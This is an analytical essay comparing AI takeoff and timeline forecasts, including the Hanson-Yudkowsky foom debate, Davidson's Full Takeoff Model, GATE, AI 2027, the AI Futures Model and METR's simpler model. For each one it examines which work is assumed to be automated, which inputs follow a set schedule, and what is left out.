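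Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is usually called distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Claude. But small distilled models can fall far short of the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

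The best open models are about three to six months behind the best closed ones, according to Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT quoted by Fast Company Middle East. This compares released models, so if the leading laboratory uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, open models are six to nine months behind that laboratory. Toner and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to grow if research accelerates.

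A rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months. A short lag between the leaders and their followers also doesn't show that the followers could have made the same progress alone. If the leaders stopped publishing and kept their best models to themselves, the lag would probably grow.

### Who has the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for a tenfold gap by copying, because the leaders copy too, especially from open models. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it reduces the compute they need only several-fold.

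How far a claim about one laboratory can differ from a claim about the field also depends on how compute is distributed. AI can do research only where there are chips to run it, whereas human researchers work at many universities and companies. Suppose a laboratory employs 10% of the field's researchers and has 40% of its research compute. If AI of the same quality replaced human researchers everywhere, the laboratory's share of research labour would rise from 10% to about 40%. If one company owned nearly all the chips, automating that company would almost amount to automating the field.

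No company is close to that position, since most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But the leaders can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen their lead in capabilities even if the compute gap stays the same.

### Could one project outrun the world?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local explosion in one AI system's abilities. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's book on the typical scenario, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big improvement in its AI's design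 and pulls ahead of everyone.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks why China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, when the country that knows most should keep pulling further ahead if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He explains that knowledge crosses borders, so China could import other countries' discoveries. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees.

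He then describes two extremes. In a local explosion, the leading projects are few and secretive, and their AI systems are too different to share improvements. One project finds a crucial algorithm first, and its seven-day lead grows into an overwhelming advantage. In a global explosion, many similar AI systems trade improvements, because an inventor earns more by selling an idea than by keeping it secret, and each system gets most of its progress from outside.

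Yudkowsky allows for mixtures of the two, but argues that high enough returns would make an explosion local regardless of other conditions. If a simple trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, a rival would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds.

In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills rather than a single trick, so a system that is good at most things needs thousands of good software modules. Since the rest of the world is already trying to improve these modules, he can't see how one small project could do it faster. Keeping its improvements secret would stop others from using them, but the project would lose the revenue from selling them. He compares such a project to a medieval blacksmith building an entire industry by himself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*,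 he adds that most innovation consists of many small advances, with only an occasional big one.

Suppose the invented laboratory's own research becomes ten times as fast while the 70% of ideas it borrows still arrive at the usual rate. If its own discoveries can replace borrowed ones, its progress becomes 3.7 times as fast (0.3 × 10 + 0.7), and faster research would raise that without limit. If it needs the borrowed ideas as well, Amdahl's law applies, and its progress becomes only 1.37 times as fast. Even infinitely fast research couldn't raise that above 1.43. Yudkowsky's scenario is close to the first case, and Hanson's argument about thousands of modules supports the second.

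*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares some of Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions with what has happened since and concludes that Hanson did a little better. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project that hoped to reach machine intelligence by entering facts by hand, and right that AI would probably come before digital copies of human brains. But he expected AI systems to be too different to share much, whereas most of the field settled on the Transformer, so an improvement made for language can also help with speech or images. He also expected algorithms to matter much more than compute, but AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because its creators ran it on GPUs.

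This record supports Hanson's view of how AI develops while people do the research, but it can't show what happens after AI takes it over. In 2014 he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which looks far too slow now that Claude leads about a quarter of the R&D work at Anthropic.

The industry has changed in ways that support both sides. The leading laboratories still use each other's methods, as Hanson expected, but they are few and keep some research private, which meets two of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local explosion. They are also nothing like a small team with tiny resources. Hanson's argument is much weaker against a company with a large share of the world's research compute, because it could run a large share of the world's automated researchers. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* addresses a similar question about countries.

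### When a claim about one laboratory is enough

A claim about automation at one laboratory is enough to predict how many researchers it will employ or whether it has reached its own safety threshold. It can also support a prediction about the laboratory's lead, since a laboratory can get ahead of its rivals while they still employ human researchers.

The size of the lead depends on how long rivals take to copy. If they are always six months behind, a leader moving at the normal pace is ahead by six months of progress. At 1.37 times that pace, the lead is worth about eight months of normal progress, and at 3.7 times, 1.85 years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a related danger, in which a company can build a larger lead before rivals respond, and is more tempted to break an agreement to slow down, the longer it can use a model before they see what it can do.

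Predicting the pace of the whole field requires more than knowing how much one laboratory has sped up. Suppose a laboratory that produces 10% of the field's algorithmic progress triples its output. If it shares everything, the field moves 20% faster. If it keeps everything secret, other laboratories gain nothing until they work out the methods themselves. The best model might still improve much faster, so forecasters should specify whether they mean the leading laboratory or the whole field.

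Slowing the field also takes more than one company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing laboratories, which get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months without a common rule and 69 months with one. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is therefore evidence that people could still stop work at OpenAI, but not across the field.

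A claim that AI progress could continue for years without any human researchers also has to cover the whole field, unless one laboratory can replace everything it borrows from the others. In the invented example, the laboratory's AI would have to produce 3.3 times as much progress as its own researchers once did, and find the kinds of ideas that used to come from outside. The laboratory could then manage without other AI researchers, but it would still need chip manufacturers.

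## How takeoff models and scenarios draw the boundary

Forecasters must settle these questions of scope before they can calculate a date. Five forecasts published since 2023 differ in which work AI takes over, which inputs grow on a schedule set in advance, and whether they model one company or the world. Most describe a *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from very useful to matching or far exceeding people at nearly all intellectual work. They define its start and end differently, so two forecasts of a three-year takeoff can describe different events.

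### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for a report published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its dates are now mainly of historical interest, but it separates the kinds of work more clearly than most later models. It follows the world's largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

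AI can increase all three terms. Automating tasks in software research improves the first, and automating tasks in hardware research improves the second. Automating tasks in the wider economy makes the world richer, which increases the third. The resulting larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks.

Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. His best-guess settings gave a takeoff of about 12 years with rising human investment alone, and about five years when AI did part of the work.

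If AI takes over half the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half, which at least doubles output. Davidson's best guess was that very large numbers of AI workers could raise this gain to at most eightfold, because the tasks people still did would limit output.

Human investment follows a schedule that changes when investors "wake up", once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, the labour and equipment in hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of people in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. Davidson based the 17% on past growth in hardware research and other research fields, and on how fast American defence and space research grew after the Second World War.

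Davidson's model reserves a fixed share of tasks for equipment, such as factories and machines, and neither people nor AI can do those tasks instead. He made a "wild guess" that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limit is the compute available for experiments. The model's automation percentage covers "cognitive" tasks, which include the part of a plumber's job that happens in her head but not her work on the pipes. So 100% automation in the model doesn't mean that robots can install machines in a chip factory.

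The model leaves out training data, practice environments and the delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work.

Davidson's model produces two different lengths of takeoff from the same simulations. The median is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. Takeoff is longer for research because Davidson assumed that research would be somewhat easier to automate, so it reaches the 20% mark, where takeoff begins, sooner. The extra 1.4 years come entirely from changing which tasks count, since the technology is the same in both cases.

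Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the newer data.

### GATE and the world economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also has separate equations for software and hardware research, but the input to both is money. Spending on software research makes every existing chip more productive, while spending on hardware research improves only the chips bought afterwards. AI automates tasks throughout the economy, which raises output, and part of that output pays for chips, chip factories, data centres and more research. AI therefore speeds up research mainly by increasing the money available for it.

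The AI Futures Project instead describes both GATE and Davidson's model as dividing software and hardware research into many tasks and automating them gradually, which fits Davidson's model much better than GATE. GATE doesn't directly show when AI will take over the work of OpenAI's researchers, because it tracks how much the world spends on research, not who does it.

GATE has a broad boundary that includes factories and data centres, and investment in the model responds to what AI can earn. But the model leaves out most of the human authority over that investment. A hypothetical planner makes all the decisions to maximise people's consumption over time, without having to persuade investors, wait for a county commission's approval or outbid rival laboratories.

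The model does represent some real obstacles as costs. Building chips faster makes each one more expensive, because suppliers can't expand instantly. Chips also wear out quickly, and the heat from computation limits how much of it the world can do. Users can add a fixed resource, such as land. They can also make the planner uncertain about what AI will be able to do, or have it undervalue research because some of the benefits go to others. But higher costs only slow construction, so they don't represent obstacles that can stop it, such as a refused permit.

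GATE leaves out data and any technological progress unrelated to AI. It also puts all labour tasks on one scale, without distinguishing manual from mental work, which its documentation lists as a limitation. The model therefore has no separate setting for the possibility that robots are much harder to develop than office software. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings predict AI that can do almost everything in 2034.

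### Factories, robots and government in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach this level, though their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but they accepted this because detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

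The calculations behind AI 2027 have a much narrower boundary than its story does. For each step from automated coding to superintelligence, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortens that time according to how much AI would speed them up. The takeoff calculation assumes that the supply of compute doesn't grow. The whole sequence takes place within 2027, so OpenBrain reaches superintelligence while people still make its chips.

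The government's role in the story changes once the research is automated. During the research stage, officials can hold OpenBrain back because they sit with the company's leaders on the committee that decides whether to continue. That decision separates the "slowdown" ending from the "race" ending. In 2028, with superintelligent AI available, governments mostly remove obstacles for industry. The United States and China create special economic zones where robot factories avoid the usual red tape, and OpenBrain starts converting car factories to make robots.

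In the story, therefore, superintelligence makes the factories possible, and the factories contribute nothing to creating it. Forethought expects this order if the software loop is strong enough on its own. People in the story also keep their legal authority for a while, but they use it to grant approval. Loudoun County has now paused approvals for ordinary data centres, so this is a bigger assumption than it may have seemed in April 2025. A reader could accept everything in the story up to the end of 2027 and still doubt that the robots would arrive in 2028.

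So far, only the early part of the scenario can be compared with real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These grades are a poor guide to the chapters about robots, which depend on much besides the pace of AI research.

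### The AI Futures Model: coding, then research taste

In December 2025, the same group replaced its calculations with the AI Futures Model, which covers the software research of one leading company. The model divides that research into coding, which determines how quickly the company can run experiments, and research taste, which determines how much it learns from each one.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
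|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the research taste of the company's best researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

In the original version, the automated coder arrives when AI can handle sufficiently long coding tasks, a date the group estimated by extrapolating METR's measurements. After that, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments, so further acceleration has to come mainly from better research taste.

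The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is parity on Cotra's scale, which is weaker than the full automation of coding that the milestone seems to describe. Suppose a company's engineers alone, or its AI alone, could produce one unit of code a day, and together they produce three. The company would be right at the milestone, indifferent between losing the engineers and losing the AI, even though laying off the engineers would cut its output by two thirds.

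The later milestones are broader but still require only cognitive work, not physical tasks such as replacing a circuit board in a data centre. Top-expert-dominating AI must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely, and superintelligence must do those jobs far better than any person.

In the model, the company's compute and human workforce grow on schedules set in advance. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, so better AI never increases the supply of chips. It also has no separate equation for data, which is implicitly assumed to improve in proportion to algorithms.

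### How the boundary moves the dates

With Lifland's settings, the new model put the arrival of a superhuman coder five years later than one of the AI 2027 models had. A superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, since it must be as productive as a coding staff in which everyone is as good as the best member, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies.

About three of the five years came from new parameter estimates and a smaller, more realistic effect of AI on research before the milestone. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year. The last year came from a change of boundary, because the new model included experiment compute as an input to software progress and the older one included only labour.

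The new model also made takeoff slower, for reasons more to do with research taste. In the AI 2027 calculation, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with only taste improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first takes three months, five doublings take about eight months at the old ratio and 22 months at the new one. Growth in compute shortens the 22 months, which is one reason very slow takeoffs are less common in the new model than in the old one.

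Lifland then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. With his settings, the model gave a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because he expected AI to also automate hardware research, hardware production and much of the economy. He also thought that companies with a huge supply of AI labour would choose research that needed less compute.

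| Lifland's forecast, December 2025 | Model's result | His own view | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% | Same as below |
| Automated coder to superintelligence in under 3 years | 43% | 60% | Unmodelled hardware and economic automation, and less compute-intensive research |
| Median date for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown errors in the model, and possible shortages of data |

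The change is four percentage points for one year and 17 for three, which makes sense given how long new chips take to reach a data centre. Lifland thinks a year might be enough for hardware automation to make a substantial difference, but three years give it much more time. The model's developers agree about the direction, and say the model gives too low a probability to takeoffs of less than ten years because it leaves out this extra growth in compute.

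By contrast, Lifland guessed that modelling data would delay automated coding a little, at least if synthetic data proved hard to rely on. Broadening the boundary therefore tends to make forecast progress faster when it adds an input that AI can multiply, and slower when it adds one that people must supply.

The 60% is a judgement, since nobody ran the model with chip factories included. The model still lacked them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), and Lifland again shortened his takeoff forecast to compensate. Halstead used a cruder method. He gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, each equally likely. Half the simulations therefore had to finish within five years, however slowly their software improved. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, in case real research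 has delays that the equations leave out.

Halstead's cap applies to the step from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and its four values are guesses. The method still shows how much leaving out hardware automation could matter. If hardware automation could plausibly turn a twenty-year takeoff into a five-year one, the slow end of the model's distribution isn't much use as a forecast.

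### The forecasts of November 2026

The group moved its dates sharply in November, after METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration it found. If progress is 1.9 times the historical rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive set of forecasts.

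All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

One extrapolation extends the trend in Anthropic's automation index and reaches the milestone in late 2027. Another extends the trend in research taste and reaches it in July or September 2027. The second is closer to the skill in question, because planning has little weight in the index.

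In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to applying METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic was automating AI research to a later step that may require more than AI research. That step is the move from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything (top-expert-dominating AI), which the AI Futures Model treats as more AI research. Many people with longer timelines think this step needs data from outside the field, and METR's report provides no evidence on whether they are right. The objection seems correct, and it weakens the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI much more than the one for the superhuman researcher.

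Tadepalli also thinks experiment compute probably drove part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the group is partly extrapolating the company's chip purchases, which the group's own model treats as an outside input. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the shift towards earlier dates reasonable but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### METR's model, in which people never finish

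Thomas Kwa of METR wanted a forecast that depended on fewer assumptions. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them, which governs how quickly coding ability accelerates, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and doesn't separate coding from research taste. Its research input is:

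research input = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^c

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Human researchers work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 99% of all tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human attention. The exponents a and c measure how much extra labour and compute help. As AI improves, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

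The model takes the growth of human labour and compute as given. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly. The model leaves out data, chip research and the wider economy.

Kwa assumes that the exponent a lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies research input by only about 1.6 to 5, compared with no automation and the same compute (100^0.1 ≈ 1.6 and 100^0.35 ≈ 5). Yet most of his simulations show research output growing 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Kwa finds that growth in compute contributes more to this output than growth in labour, so his forecast about automating research is largely a forecast that people will keep making and buying chips.

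Under the formula, a laboratory can also be almost completely automated by the usual measure and still fail the removal test. If L is zero, research input is zero even when AI does 99.99% of the tasks, so research would stop the day the last researchers left. Going from 99% to 99.9% automation makes each researcher count for ten times as much, so the last percentage point increases research input more than the previous ninety.

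Kwa deliberately made the cautious assumption that the curve never reaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, the equivalent curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% and AI eventually does all the coding. Kwa fairly calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but his own curve also assumes the outcome. Some important task might always need a person, or AI might learn the last one next year, and neither curve is evidence about which will happen.

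METR gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. The difference hardly matters, since Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. But he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### Forecasts that cover different work

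Davidson's median takeoff is about three years, and Lifland gives a 60% chance of a takeoff within three years, but they define takeoff differently, so the similar figures don't mean that the forecasts agree. Davidson measures from when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them as well as a professional. Lifland measures from when AI can replace a company's coders to superintelligence, which is well past Davidson's endpoint.

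Forecast dates are also hard to compare. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028, four years before Kwa's date for 99% automation. Part of that gap must come from the difference in milestones, since Kokotajlo's covers coding and Kwa's covers all AI research. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 seems more comparable to Kwa's 2032 milestone, but it requires AI to work without any human researchers, which his model rules out. It also draws on nine more months of evidence.

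The broadest milestones are a little easier to compare. Davidson's milestone for 2043, GATE's for 2034 and the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI all involve work far beyond AI research, but they differ in which work they include. Davidson includes the mental part of physical jobs, GATE doesn't separate physical work from mental work, and the AI Futures Project counts only remote jobs. None of the three dates is a forecast of when chip factories could run without people.

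The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as its milestones. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, it was unclear about this assumption, which some of the forecasters were already making although the supplementary materials implied the opposite. The forecast therefore excludes the effects of pauses, permits and export orders. If OpenAI stopped training for a year and the milestone slipped to 2028, the delay would not make the forecast wrong.

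Mowshowitz adds that people use "timelines" for several other things, including the time until AI affects the physical world and the time until people are in practice out of the research loop. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher for months before it let the system work without people, so a forecast of the capability can come true well before a forecast of its use.

The most useful comparisons keep the milestone fixed and change one thing in the model, as the AI Futures Project did when it isolated the effect of experiment compute. The table lists what someone would have to hold constant to compare the five forecasts.

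| Forecast | What AI automates | What follows an outside schedule | What is left out | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | Cognitive tasks in software research, hardware research and the economy | Growth in human research and in the share of resources going to AI | Data, practice environments, delays in deployment | The world and its largest training run |
| GATE, 2025 | Labour tasks across the economy | Little, because a planner chooses investment | Data, competing companies, progress unrelated to AI | The world economy |
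| AI 2027, April 2025 | Coding and AI research, then factories and robots in the story | Compute, held constant in the takeoff calculation | Chip production, in the calculation but not in the story | A fictional leading company, then whole countries |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 and 2026 updates | Coding, then research taste, with a rough estimate for other cognitive work | The company's compute and human workforce | AI's effect on chips and the economy, separate modelling of data, deliberate slowdowns | The leading company |
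| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | A growing share of AI research tasks, never all of them | Compute and human researchers | Separate research taste, data, AI's effect on chips and the economy | AI development, with no particular company specified |
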